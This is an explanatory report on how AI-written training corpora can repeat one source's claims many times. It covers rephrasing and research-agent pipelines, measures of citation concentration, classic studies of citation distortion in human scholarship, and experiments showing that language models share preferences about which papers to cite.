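# Single-source dependence and claim distortion in AI-written training corpora

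## How AI-written training text is made and why shared sources matter

Large language models learn from text, and other language models now write much of that text. Most of the learning happens in pretraining, when developers feed a new model trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjust it after each batch to predict the next token better. Two shorter stages, mid-training and post-training, then use more selective data to teach skills such as coding, searching the web or following instructions.

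Until a few years ago, almost all pretraining text was written by people and collected by crawling the public web. The supply of good web text has not kept up with demand, so developers now use models to write more. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, 2026) describes six open models whose pretraining data includes about 10 trillion model-written tokens; four of the six trained on 22 trillion tokens in all. *NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026) reports that rephrased and augmented web text commonly contributes tens of billions to trillions of tokens. A body of such text is a synthetic training corpus, and the model that writes it is the generator.

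A synthetic corpus can state one claim in thousands of differently worded documents. If the claim in all of them comes from the same source, they amount to only one piece of evidence for it. How much evidence they provide therefore depends on how the developer produced them.

### Three production methods

In the dominant method, the developer gives the generator a real web page with an instruction to rewrite it, then adds the rewritten version to the training text. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) describes two typical instructions, one to turn the page into clear, well-structured English in the style of Wikipedia and the other to recast its content as questions and answers. Pratyush Maini and colleagues introduced the approach in 2024 under the name WRAP (Web Rephrase Augmented Pre-training). NVIDIA scaled it to trillions of tokens with Nemotron-CC, an open corpus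 drawn from the public web archive Common Crawl. The data company DatologyAI added more varied rewriting styles in *BeyondWeb* (2025), which lists Kimi K2, Qwen-2.5, Grok and GPT-5 among the models whose developers report heavy use of rephrasing or gains from it.

Newer open models also rely on AI-written text. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA used five prompts to rewrite pages from 110 Common Crawl snapshots, which produced 2.1 trillion new tokens. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), filtered and synthetic web text together make up about 49% of the first 15 trillion training tokens and 38% of the last 5 trillion. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens, about 6.5 trillion of them rephrased web text.

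Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, compared rewriting prompts and generators of many sizes, then released FinePhrase, an open set of 486 billion rephrased tokens. They found that small generators can be enough: for most prompts, those above roughly one billion parameters brought no further benefit. They measured benefit by the benchmark score of a model trained on the output, which doesn't show whether a small generator preserves a claim's numbers and hedges.

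A different method expands a limited set of seeds, the real documents or passages from which the generator writes. Early versions used little more than topics. In 2023, Microsoft trained Phi-1.5 largely on synthetic textbooks. The open dataset Cosmopedia followed, with more than 39 million textbooks, blog posts and stories that Mixtral-8x7B wrote from prompts on chosen subjects. Much of the content in such text comes from what the generator learned in training. *BeyondWeb* warns that such text can carry over the generator's biases, gaps and inventions, and risks model collapse, a loss of quality or variety as successive models train on model output.

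Later work stays closer to the seed text. In *Continually Self-Improving AI*, Yang (2026) presents EntiGraph as a way to teach a model the contents of a small specialised collection. A generator writes many texts about the links between the people, places and ideas in each document. The company PleIAs built the SYNTH corpus of *It's All Training* (2026) mainly from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. NVIDIA also used Wikipedia for part of the *Nemotron 3 Ultra* data. It extracted factual statements from articles, then had a model turn each one into a question.

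The remaining method uses deep research agents, systems that search, read and write a long report with citations. Meituan's LongCat team describes the steps in *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026). Several planning agents search the web separately and propose outlines, which other agents merge into one plan with questions and possible sources for each section. Research agents then each search further and write one section with citations. Editing agents remove repetition and resolve conflicts, using facts and citations already in the draft. The team uses research tasks and recorded runs from this system in the mid-training and post-training of its general-purpose models.

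Published collections of agent-written reports are small:

- Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *QUEST*, trained on 8,000 synthetic tasks and released the data.
- *MIRA* (2026) uses about 4,600 recorded report-writing runs by one model, Kimi K2.6.
- *Fathom-DeepResearch* (2025) has 2,500 questions with plans and citation-dense reports distilled from GPT-5.

The citations in these sets do not necessarily reflect how the text was written. In Xie and colleagues' pipeline, one model researches and drafts, another polishes the open-ended reports, and GPT-5-mini then adds inline citations using the reasoning trace and a log of visited pages. Other developers train on related material. *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) pairs human-written reports with reconstructed queries, and *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes synthetic records of agents planning, reasoning and making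 decisions.

One part of the *K2-Horizon* data comes closest to research reports at pretraining scale. The team collected about 6 million questions, retrieved eight web documents for each, and had a single generator, GPT-OSS-120B, write texts from them in set forms such as research abstracts, legal memoranda and lesson plans. This produced 1.1 billion texts totalling 3.18 trillion tokens, but the description of these texts does not mention citations. Two other projects also come close. In *OSSAS (Open Source Summaries at Scale)*, Schuhmann, Singh and colleagues (2025) set out to produce structured summaries of about 100 million research papers, each covering a single paper. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) released a research corpus that AI agents produced without scientific input from people, but not as training data. As of late 2026, no developer appears to have published a pretraining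 corpus of cited research reports. Closed laboratories disclose little about their data, so private ones may exist.

### Three levels of dependence

A single report with thirty references may take most of its claims from one review article and cite the other sources without relying on them. A careful reader needs only the report and its sources to detect this dependence. It could arise in the LongCat design, for example, because every research agent receives the same plan with the same source leads.

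Dependence across reports is harder to see, because each report may look well supported even when all of them take a claim from the same place. Single-source dependence means that many documents state a claim but their support traces back to one root source, the document that first supplied the evidence. The *K2-Horizon* figures show how a pipeline can build this in. It has 1.1 billion texts for 6 million questions, or nearly 190 per question, and all the texts for a question are written from the same eight retrieved documents. If only one of the eight covers a given point, an error there can reach every text that uses the point.

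Finally, all the reports can share a generator and its preferences about what to search for, which sources to use and how to phrase a finding. GPT-OSS-120B ended 73% of the programming tasks it wrote for *K2-Horizon* with "Good luck!", and the team stripped the phrase out. A preference for certain sources is harder to remove because it leaves no fixed phrase to delete. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) ran the same prompt three times on each of the deep research tools from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The resulting reports cited 157 research papers in total, of which 136 appeared only in reports from a single company's tool and 3 appeared in all nine runs. This suggests that the generator affects which papers a report cites, but it doesn't show how strongly, because the test used one prompt on one subject and repeated runs of the same tool also differed markedly.

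Generator preferences also spread between organisations through shared data. NVIDIA used one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, for all the synthetic rephrasing in version 2.1 of Nemotron-CC. *K2-Horizon* lists about 2.1 trillion tokens of that rephrased text among its available training data. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) draws most of its web data from the Nemotron-CC releases, including synthetic variants. Models from separate teams may therefore agree partly because they were trained on text rewritten by the same model.

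### Why copied agreement is not confirmation

Suppose 100 reports state the same claim, and each has a 10% chance of distorting it by changing its scope, certainty, numbers or meaning. If the errors are independent, about 10 reports are wrong, give or take 3. The chance that more than half are wrong is below one in a billion billion, so a reader who follows the majority gets the claim right.

Now suppose all 100 reports copy one earlier restatement, which had a 10% chance of being distorted. There is then a 90% chance that every report is right and a 10% chance that all 100 repeat the same error. Over many claims, the average is still 10 wrong reports per 100, so the average error rate alone does not distinguish the two situations.

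Agreement between reports is weaker evidence when they share a source. Suppose a reader is undecided on a yes-or-no claim, with even odds either way. One report that is right nine times in ten moves the odds to 9 to 1. A second, equally reliable report that independently agrees moves them to 81 to 1, and a third to 729 to 1. If the second and third reports copied the first, the odds stay at 9 to 1.

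Real corpora probably fall between these extremes. Suppose there are ten independent restatements and ten reports copy each one. A wrong majority then requires at least six distorted restatements, which happens about once in 6,800 cases. In general, if ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two reports, averaging n reports reduces error only as much as averaging n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. This standard formula gives ten for the example above, where ρ is 1/11, and one when all the reports copy a single restatement, where ρ is 1.

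The K2 Team trained on most of its synthetic text without verifying it, and *K2-Horizon* defends this by treating each token as a training label. On that view, a wrong answer is ordinary label noise because it spoils only a few labels among thousands of good ones. The argument is reasonable for scattered arithmetic errors but weaker for a factual error in a retrieved document, because nearly 190 texts can repeat that error. Next-token training does not check whether documents are independent, so a claim in 100 documents supplies 100 training examples even if 99 of them copied it from the other one. Removing duplicates helps only where the wording also matches.

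### Measuring concentration

Source concentration is the degree to which citations go to a small share of the available sources. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which economists use for market shares, adds up the squared share of each source:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squared citation shares. Four sources with a quarter of the citations each have an HHI of 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. If one source has 70% and the other three have 10% each, the HHI is 0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52. The effective number of sources is 1/HHI, which is 4 in the even case and about 1.9 in the uneven one, so the uneven case is about as concentrated as two equal sources.

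The Gini coefficient measures how unevenly citations are distributed among sources. It is 0 when every source receives the same number of citations and approaches 1 when one source among many receives them all. The calculation ranks the n sources from least to most cited, multiplies each source's citation count by its rank, and adds the products. It then doubles that sum, divides by n times the total number of citations, and subtracts (n + 1)/n. For counts of 1, 1, 1 and 7, the products add up to 34, and the coefficient is 68/40 − 5/4 = 0.45.

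| Citations per source | HHI | Effective number | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 0.25 | 4.0 | 0 |
| 7, 1, 1, 1 | 0.52 | 1.9 | 0.45 |
| 7, 1, 1, 1 and six uncited sources | 0.52 | 1.9 | 0.78 |

The table shows why one measure is not enough. The Gini coefficient is the same for two equally cited sources as for four, and it rises sharply when the analyst includes available sources that nobody cited. Uncited sources do not affect HHI.

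The effective number of sources depends as much on what is counted as on the formula. Suppose 100 reports each cite ten sources equally. Each report on its own has an effective number of 10. When the citations are pooled, the effective number is 1,000 if no two reports share a source, but still 10 if they all cite the same ten. Even the pooled figure counts documents rather than root sources, so a thousand cited pages that all repeat one press release count as a thousand sources. Measures of wording also miss this problem. The K2 Team checked diversity by how well its texts compress, which detects repeated strings but not differently worded texts with a common origin.

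### Three kinds of citation failure

A fabricated citation refers to a work that does not exist. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* compares deep research tools and reports that Google's Gemini produced three such references in three runs, including one with an invented preprint identifier. Readers can usually catch a fabricated citation by looking it up.

In a quotation error, the cited source is real but does not say what the text attributes to it. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) describes an agent's report that said a $1 billion AI investment by the accounting firm PwC US came to roughly 0.5% of annual fee income. The percentage was not in the cited source; the agent had taken it from a LinkedIn post and a PwC article that it did not cite. A true claim can therefore still involve a quotation error, and finding the error requires a person or a language model judge to compare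 the sentence with its source.

The last kind is a faithful citation of a false source. For example, a news article might turn a 5% reduction in a clinical trial into 50%, and a report might accurately cite the article for the 50%. The reference exists and supports the sentence, so it passes both checks. A thousand reports could accurately cite the article or later texts that repeat its figure. In 2009, Steven Greenberg traced a similar spread of unfounded authority through a network of biomedical papers. To find the error, a checker has to follow the citations back to the trial.

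## Human scholarship: studies of citation networks and misquotation

Generators write largely from text that people wrote, so errors in human scholarship can enter a synthetic corpus even when the generator copies its source perfectly. Researchers have also traced single claims through decades of papers and shown how a claim can gain support through citation alone.

### One claim in 242 papers

Inclusion body myositis is a muscle disease. Many specialists came to believe that patients' muscle fibres produce β amyloid, the protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that it injures the fibres. At least 200 journal articles stated this belief, and it guided research and treatment trials. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) examined what each published statement of the belief relied on, without testing whether the belief was true.

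Greenberg, a neurologist, began with 766 English-language PubMed papers that might discuss muscle disease together with β amyloid, its precursor protein or that protein's RNA transcript. Of these, 242 discussed the molecules in inclusion body myositis. He collected every statement of the belief and the citations accompanying it, and noted whether each paper contained experimental data on the claim, reviewed the disease, described animal or cell models, or did something else. He also labelled each citation supportive, neutral or critical. The resulting network, with papers as points and citations as arrows between them, contained 675 citations and was complete up to October 2007. A second investigator checked 17% of the papers, including all those with primary data.

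An algorithm then ranked the papers by authority, which depends on how many papers cite a paper and how authoritative those papers' other references are. The ten most authoritative papers all supported the claim. Only four had experimental data on it, and all four came from one laboratory. Two of the four probably reported mostly the same data without citing each other. The four papers lacked counts of affected fibres, and their reagents could not reliably distinguish β amyloid from its precursor.

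Six other papers had data that weakened or contradicted the claim. Three of them, from independent laboratories, examined 35 patients in total and found no affected fibres in 28 and at most five in each of the other seven. A typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibres. Two more, from the laboratory behind the four authoritative papers, reported that the precursor protein and its transcript also appear in regenerating fibres in other muscle diseases, so their presence is not specific to this disease.

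### How the claim gained support

Greenberg named several mechanisms that together made the claim look established. One was citation bias, the systematic neglect of papers that conflict with a claim. Of the 214 citations to the ten papers with primary data, 94% went to the four supportive papers and 6% to the six critical ones. The laboratory's authors never cited one of their own critical papers on β amyloid, but cited other primary data on the subject 104 times. In 17 papers presenting animal or cell models of the disease, 31 of 32 citations to primary data went to the four supportive papers.

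Amplification occurs when authors support a claim by citing papers that contain no data on it, such as reviews. To measure it, Greenberg counted citation paths, the chains of citations that lead from one paper to another. Between 1996 and 2007, the number of supportive citations grew sevenfold, to 636, while the number of supportive paths grew 777-fold, to 220,553. Critical citations numbered 21 and formed 28 paths. One review was on 63% of all paths. Four reviews from a single research group accounted for 95%, compared with about 8% for four papers picked at random.

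Path counts grow this fast because each citation to a paper combines with each citation that paper makes. If ten papers cite a review and the review cites four data papers, those 14 citations create 40 two-step paths. The 220,553 paths show how heavily the literature depended on a few intermediaries, but they do not measure how much evidence there was or how many people it persuaded.

In citation diversion, an author cites a real finding but changes its meaning. One paper reported no β amyloid or precursor protein in three of five patients and only a "few fibres" with either in the other two. Three later papers cited that paper as confirmation of the claim. Over the next ten years, those three citations grew into 7,848 supportive citation paths.

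Citation transmutation turns a hypothesis into a fact without new data. Some authors held that β amyloid accumulates before the other abnormalities of the disease. An early paper proposed only that certain deposits "may represent early changes", but a later one cited it to support the unqualified statement that the deposits come first. In all, 27 papers stated this idea as a hypothesis, a likelihood or a fact, and supported it with 37 citations. Nine of these were dead-end citations, meaning that the cited paper did not address the order of events. Seven papers also cited conference abstracts as if they were full papers, which introduced claims whose methods and data nobody had reviewed.

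Greenberg found the same practices in grant proposals. He used freedom of information law to obtain nine funded proposals from the US National Institutes of Health. Eight contained citation bias or some form of invention, his term for mechanisms such as diversion, transmutation and dead-end citation.

To test how much the bias mattered, he simulated a network in which every supportive statement also cited the critical findings available at the time. Five of the six critical papers then became authorities alongside the supportive ones, so citation bias was enough to explain the one-sided ranking. The simulation cannot show that specialists would have changed their minds, because it added citations to the critical papers and the algorithm ranks papers only by citations.

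The study covers one claim, which Greenberg chose for its importance to patients and not at random. He did most of the coding himself, and he acknowledges that people can reasonably read the same statement differently. His network shows that broad agreement in a literature can rest on thin data, but the study doesn't estimate how often this happens. Auditors can apply his method elsewhere.

### How often authors misquote their sources

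Researchers estimate how often misquotation occurs by sampling citations across many articles and comparing each with its source. Baethge and Jergas (2025) combined 46 such studies, covering about 32,000 quotations, in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*. In this field, a "quotation" is any statement that relies on a cited source, whether or not it repeats the source's words. Baethge and Jergas estimate that 16.9% of quotations are wrong and 8.0% contain major errors.

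A major error seriously misrepresents the source. In one early example, authors made a firm statement about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome and cited sources that never mentioned the condition. A minor error leaves the main point intact, as when an article refers to 42 patients and the source describes 42 abscesses in 40 patients. The total also includes secondary quotations, an estimated 5.3% of quotations, in which an author cites a review or other intermediary for a finding that first appeared elsewhere. Secondary quotation may leave the claim unchanged, but the habit makes amplification possible.

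The studies behind this average differ widely. The average's 95% confidence interval is 14.1% to 20.0%, but a new study of the same kind could plausibly find anything from 5% to 46%. Medical specialty and study quality do not explain the spread in total errors. Differences in judgement probably explain some of it. Raters agreed fairly well in the seven studies that reported agreement, but *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) describes one study in which raters agreed poorly on minor errors.

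The error rate also depends on whether a study counts references or quotations. Many studies sampled references and reported wrong quotations per reference, although an article often cites the same reference several times. If an article cites 100 references a total of 156 times and 20 of those quotations are wrong, the error rate is 20% per reference but about 13% per quotation. For 22 studies that did not give the number of quotations, Baethge and Jergas estimated it by multiplying the number of references by 1.56, the average from studies that gave both figures.

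After this adjustment, the 22 studies have an average error rate of 12.7%, compared with 21.5% in the other 24. Without it, the 22 studies would average about 20%, so the adjustment accounts for most of the gap. If some research teams checked only one quotation per reference, the adjustment makes their error rates too low. Baethge and Jergas regard their overall estimate as conservative.

Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles*, made a similar adjustment but left out secondary quotations where the data allowed. The three reviews give these estimates:

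| Review | Studies | Wrong quotations | Main basis of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jergas and Baethge | 28 | 25.4% | References |
| Mogull | 15 | 14.5% | Quotations, mostly without secondary ones |
| Baethge and Jergas | 46 | 16.9% | Quotations, including secondary ones |

The drop from 25.4% to 16.9% is mainly due to a change in method. When Baethge and Jergas applied the newer method to the original 28 studies, they got 17.0%. They also found no trend across quotations published between 1984 and 2022, so the drop is not evidence that authors became more careful. Most of that period came before AI writing tools, so the estimate can serve as a human baseline for later audits of AI-written reports.

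Rates in other fields look similar, though definitions differ. Cory Cobb and colleagues checked 3,347 citing claims in leading psychology journals and found that about 19% left out crucial nuances or misrepresented the source, as Chen, Teplitskiy and Jurgens (2025) note in *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation*. For prestigious science journals, *SemanticCite* (2025) gives an average rate of 25%.

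Most of the medical studies examined original research articles, and few examined reviews. This gap matters because most citation paths in the β amyloid network ran through reviews. A misquotation in a widely cited review could spread much further than one in an ordinary paper, and the average error rate does not measure that spread.

### A five-sentence letter on opioid addiction

In 1980 Jane Porter and Hershel Jick published a five-sentence letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They had searched the records of 39,946 hospital patients, of whom 11,882 had received at least one narcotic. The letter, which the blog post *The Risk of Opioid Addiction* quotes, reports only four reasonably well documented cases of addiction among patients with no history of it, or about one for every 3,000 patients given a narcotic. The figure reflects what hospital staff recorded and could not show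 what happens when people take opioids at home for months or years.

Other authors used the letter to support much broader claims. In 2017 Pamela Leung and colleagues examined all 608 citations they could find, with two reviewers reading each one independently. The Association of Health Care Journalists reports in *A cautionary tale* that 72% of the citations presented the letter as evidence that opioid treatment rarely leads to addiction. In 81%, the authors did not mention that the patients were in hospital. Citations more than doubled in 1996, around the time the painkiller OxyContin reached the market. CBS News quotes one citing author who wrote that patients with pain and no history of abuse were "literally at no risk for addiction".

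In this case, unlike in the β amyloid network, the citing authors named the original source. Anyone who followed the reference would have reached the right document, but they would have had to compare the two texts to notice that the hospital setting was missing. The case also shows single-source dependence, because hundreds of citations added no new patients to the original records.

Leung and colleagues chose the letter because of its reputation, so their percentages do not apply to citations in general. Their count also cannot show how much the letter changed prescribing, because drug marketing and other studies could have influenced doctors at the same time.

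### Copied misprints and unread papers

An author can misquote a source after reading it carelessly or without reading it at all. Researchers can use printing errors to estimate how often authors copy references from one another. If two authors cite the same article with the same wrong page number, one probably copied the reference from the other or both copied it from a third.

In *Read before you cite!*, Simkin and Roychowdhury used repeated misprints to estimate how many authors had copied their reference to a 1973 physics paper by John Kosterlitz and David Thouless. Among about 4,300 citations they found 196 with misprints, but only 45 different misprints, one of which appeared 78 times. If every repeated misprint is a copy, at least 151 of the 196 authors copied the reference, and at most 45 (23%) could have taken it from the original.

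Authors who introduced a new misprint may also have been copying, so the researchers built a model. In it, each new author finds the reference in an existing paper. With probability R the author takes the details from the original, and otherwise copies them from that paper. Either way, the author adds a new misprint with a small fixed probability. For N citations containing T misprints, D of them distinct, the model gives:

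R = (D / T) × (N − T) / (N − D)

For the 1973 paper, this value is about 0.22. Correcting further for the first citations, which had no misprints to copy, lowers it to 0.17. Simkin and Roychowdhury's larger study of twelve well-known physics papers, *Stochastic modeling of citation slips*, put the combined value at 0.18 and concluded that authors copy 70–90% of citations from other reference lists.

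Critics objected that different authors could easily make the same misprint independently. Simkin and Roychowdhury replied that even if one in every 50 authors who made a misprint happened to make the most common one, it would have appeared about four times, not 78. Some repeats came from authors who reused their own faulty reference, and allowing for them raises the simple estimate from 23% to 29%. The citation database had also introduced some errors, since 16 of the 88 misprints the researchers checked did not appear in the articles.

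More seriously, an author can read a paper and still copy its reference from somewhere else. Simkin and Roychowdhury treat copying as a sign of not reading but concede that they cannot prove it. Another physicist put the share of citing authors who read the original closer to 50%, according to a 2003 newsletter from the US Office of Research Integrity (ORI). The twelve papers were also famous, and authors may be more willing to cite a classic without reading it.

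Other evidence confirms that citation errors are copied but doesn't establish a precise rate. *Theory of citing* (2011) recounts a study by Robert Broadus of 148 papers that cited both a well-known book and an article whose title the book misquoted. Of these papers, 34 (23%) repeated the book's error. Mindwise's *Citing is Easy, Reading is Hard* describes a psychology editorial that gave the wrong title for a classic paper, and 21 other papers later repeated the error. The article also mentions a survey in which more than three quarters of authors admitted citing papers they had only partly read.

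### Measuring changes across millions of citations

A copied page number does little harm, but an author who relies on an intermediary may also copy its version of the claim. Chen and colleagues tested this with about 13 million sentence pairs from a large collection of full-text papers. Each pair matches a sentence reporting a finding from one source with the closest result or conclusion in that source. A trained model scored how closely the two agree in scientific information, from 1 (completely different claims) to 5 (identical claims). Most scores were around 3.5.

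The team then compared two groups of papers that cited the same claim in the same original paper. The first group cited only the original, while the second also cited an intermediary paper that had cited it. With publication year and field matched, the second group's scores were 0.06 points lower on average. When the intermediary had represented the original poorly, later papers tended to do so too. Chen and colleagues call this a "telephone effect", after the game in which a whispered message changes as players pass it on.

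The average effect is small, at 1.5% of the distance between the lowest and highest scores, though an average could hide a few serious distortions. It is also hard to attribute to copying. Authors who cite an intermediary may be summarising several findings at once, which would lower the score without making the sentence wrong. If a claim is hard to paraphrase, the intermediary and the later paper could also score low independently. Chen and colleagues caution that their score does not directly measure miscitation.

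Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Are Citations Wrong?*, sort errors more finely, into nine types that include altered numbers, reversed findings, overgeneralisation and claims that the source supports only in part. Their 1,453 examples cannot show how common each type is, because researchers constructed most of the errors by altering correct citations. The eight language models they tested had the most trouble with errors that can be recognised only by understanding meaning, such as overgeneralisation. An automated count could therefore easily miss a change of scope like the one in many citations of Porter and Jick's letter.

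Larger automated audits check only whether the cited works exist. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) covers 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* reports a separate audit, which found that 4,046 of 97.1 million references in biomedical papers were fabricated, or about one in 24,000. The medical studies that checked quotations by hand found about one in six wrong, so an audit that checks only for existence would miss nearly all the errors in such a literature.

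### Why careful people can agree on a false claim

Copying a claim can make sense when colleagues may know more, and Greenberg suggests that the β amyloid belief may have been an information cascade. The economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch set out the theory of these cascades in 1992. In a simple version of their model, people decide one after another whether to accept a claim that is equally likely to be true or false. Each has a private piece of evidence that points the right way with the same probability, say 70%. Everyone can see earlier decisions but not the evidence behind them.

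1. The first person follows their own evidence.
2. The second can infer the first person's evidence from the decision. If their own evidence agrees, they make the same choice. If it conflicts, the two pieces cancel out and they toss a coin.
3. If the first two both accept the claim, the third accepts it too, even with evidence against it, because two acceptances outweigh one contrary piece of evidence.
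4. The fourth knows that the third would have accepted either way and learns nothing from that decision. The fourth therefore faces the same choice as the third and also accepts, as does everyone after.

Two early rejections start a cascade of rejection in the same way. If the first two people disagree, their evidence cancels out and the process starts again with the third. The first two decisions start a correct cascade 59.5% of the time and a wrong one 19.5% of the time. Allowing for restarts, about a quarter of all groups settle on the wrong answer. A group of 100 people who pooled their evidence would almost never get it wrong.

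After 100 acceptances in a row, the odds that the claim is true are still about 3 to 1, the same as after the first two. This makes cascades fragile in theory. If someone publishes one piece of contrary evidence of the same quality, the next person whose private evidence also points against the claim will reject it.

Scientific citation differs from the model in ways that can make false agreement last longer. The contrary evidence on β amyloid was already public, but it was hard to find because no review mentioned it. Greenberg notes that many authors may not have known about it. People in the model also gain only by being right, whereas researchers may find it easier to publish and win grants if they repeat an accepted claim. Each person in the model decides once, but a research group can publish several reviews that later authors may count as separate support.

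The claim stays the same in the model, but in practice it can change as authors cite one another. Some papers came to describe early β amyloid deposits as a fact, so an author who trusted them accepted a stronger claim than the original researchers had proposed.

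## Controlled experiments on which papers models choose to cite

Researchers working on β amyloid could see which papers their colleagues cited, and later authors picked up the same references from reviews. A language model might concentrate its citations on a few papers for similar reasons, because it follows signs of prestige or uses a search tool that ranks famous papers first. It might also favour certain papers because of what their abstracts say. A developer can hide citation counts from the model or widen its search, but a preference within the model itself would affect every report it writes.

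### Eleven models and the same 120 papers

In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) isolated this preference by removing the other influences. They collected 120 real papers on knowledge distillation, a way of training a small model to imitate a larger one. Each paper had 50 to 500 citations, which excluded obscure papers and classics.

Each of 120 prompts gave a model 30 papers, drawn at random from the set, and asked for a short review or position piece that cited at most ten of them. The model saw real titles and abstracts with invented surnames and random years, but no journal names or citation counts. Over the 120 prompts, each paper appeared about 30 times. At most 1.2% of any model's citations were to works outside the supplied list, and the researchers removed those cases.

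For comparison, the researchers simulated a model with no preferences. They kept each prompt's 30 papers and number of citations, but picked the cited papers at random. Some papers were picked more often by chance, so the twelve most-cited papers, a tenth of the set, received 15.6% of citations instead of 10%. For the eleven real models, the top twelve received between 23.3% and 30.2%. The table shows seven of these models, with the effective number of sources calculated as 1/HHI.

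| Selector | Share of top tenth | HHI | Effective number of papers | Never cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.2% | 0.0146 | 68 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28.8% | 0.0157 | 64 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28.3% | 0.0156 | 64 | 20 |
| GPT-5 | 27.8% | 0.0154 | 65 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 27.1% | 0.0143 | 70 | 11 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 24.3% | 0.0127 | 79 | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.3% | 0.0120 | 83 | 2 |
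| Random choice | 15.6% | 0.0091 | 110 | 0 |

An effective number of 64 is far from dependence on one or two papers, but the design limits how concentrated the citations can become. A random panel of 30 contains, on average, only three of a model's twelve favourite papers. A model that cited all twelve whenever they appeared would therefore give them about 30% of its citations, and the highest shares in the table are close to that. A model searching freely could cite the same favourites in every report.

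The papers that models never cited are stronger evidence of a stable preference. Each paper had a 25% chance of appearing in a prompt and, if the model chose at random, about a 33% chance of being cited when it appeared. Its chance of being cited in any one prompt was therefore about 8.3%, and its chance of never being cited in 120 prompts was 0.917¹²⁰, or about 3 in 100,000. Yet even Claude Haiku 4.5, whose citations were the least concentrated, never cited two of the papers. The smaller and older models were generally closest to random choice, so these results give no reason to expect more capable models to spread their citations more widely.

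### A shared preference

To compare models, Alemohammad and colleagues scored each paper by taking its citation rate when shown and subtracting the rate expected under random choice. A paper that appeared 30 times and received 21 citations would score 0.70 − 0.33 = 0.37. A model's 120 scores form its preference map.

The maps were similar, with an average correlation between two models of 0.65, or 0.71 after correcting for chance variation. Models from the same company agreed only slightly more (0.77 to 0.83) than models from different companies (0.63 to 0.70). In 2.5% of the cases where a paper appeared, all eleven models cited it, compared with about five in a million if they had chosen independently. In 19% of cases, no model cited it, compared with about 1% for independent choices.

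The models tended to favour papers on core methods and theory over applied work. "Distilling Knowledge by Mimicking Features" was near the top of the shared map, and a paper on 3D object detection was near the bottom. A simple text model could partly predict a paper's score from its title and abstract, with a correlation of 0.47 on papers it was not trained on.

The models may have recognised the wording of these papers from training. To test this, the researchers had all eleven models rewrite the titles and abstracts, then ran GPT-5 mini on the new versions. Four sets of rewrites clearly changed the wording while keeping the meaning, and with these the map barely changed (correlations of 0.96 to 1.00). In another test, the researchers attached each title and abstract to a different paper's surname, year and positions in the prompts. GPT-5 mini's preferences stayed with the titles and abstracts.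 Content explained about 90% of the variation in its map. The invented surnames and random years together explained about 5%, although they carried no information about the papers.

These tests rule out memorised wording, but a model could still recognise a paper from its ideas and have learned its reputation in training. The models' shared preferences may therefore reflect past citation habits or a common judgement about what a citable paper looks like. In either case, if one generator writes a hundred reports on a topic for a synthetic corpus, it will tend to leave out the same papers each time, even when its search finds them.

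### Why using several models helps little

An obvious remedy is to divide the writing among models from different companies. How much this helps depends on how much of the preference the models share. Two ten-paper reference lists from random panels have about 0.83 papers in common by chance. Two lists from the same model have about 0.50 more in common, and Alemohammad and colleagues prove that this extra overlap, summed over all pairs of lists, is equivalent to the excess in HHI.

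Mixing reduces the part of a preference that is peculiar to each model and leaves the shared part untouched. If L models have equally strong preferences and any two maps correlate at r, an equal mixture keeps roughly this fraction of a single model's excess:

r + (1 − r) / L

With r at 0.7 and eleven models, the formula gives 73% as the share of the excess that remains. The measured share for an equal mixture of all eleven was 72%. Adding more models of the same kind could never bring this share below 70%.

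The researchers also searched for the best unequal mixture, choosing the weights on half the prompts and testing them on the other half. The best mixture used only the three least concentrated of the eleven models and still left 55% of the excess (95% confidence interval 49% to 61%). The best single model left 60%, so most of the improvement came from dropping the most selective models and little came from variety.

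### The comparison with experts

As a test of whether differences in relevance could explain the concentrated citations, eight researchers familiar with knowledge distillation completed 53 of the prompts under the same conditions. Their twelve most-cited papers received 18.9% of citations, almost the same as the 18.7% expected from random choice on those prompts, while the models' shares were 24.5% to 31.9%. The researchers only had to select papers, whereas the models also wrote a text, but the gap remained when the models were asked only for a list.

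This comparison is weaker than the evidence about the models. One person completed 41 of the 53 prompts. The experts' choices on half the prompts barely predicted their choices on the other half, and the experts agreed with the models no more often than chance. Specialists with settled views about which papers matter should be more consistent. The experts may have chosen quickly, or all 120 papers may have seemed equally suitable because the assigned topic, "Knowledge distillation or model compression in deep learning", was so broad. Alemohammad and colleagues calculate that any preference in the experts' pooled choices was at most about 7.5% as strong as the average model's. That limit does not apply to individual experts, because their preferences can cancel out when pooled.

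The result also depends on the limit of ten citations. In trial runs without it, models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers, and their citations were no more concentrated than random choices would be. A generator that cites nearly everything it retrieves might therefore show little of this preference. But most searches return more papers than a report can use, so the generator usually has to choose among them.

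The experiment covers one topic and tests only how the model chooses among papers it has already been given. Live search concentrates citations further by limiting which papers the model sees.

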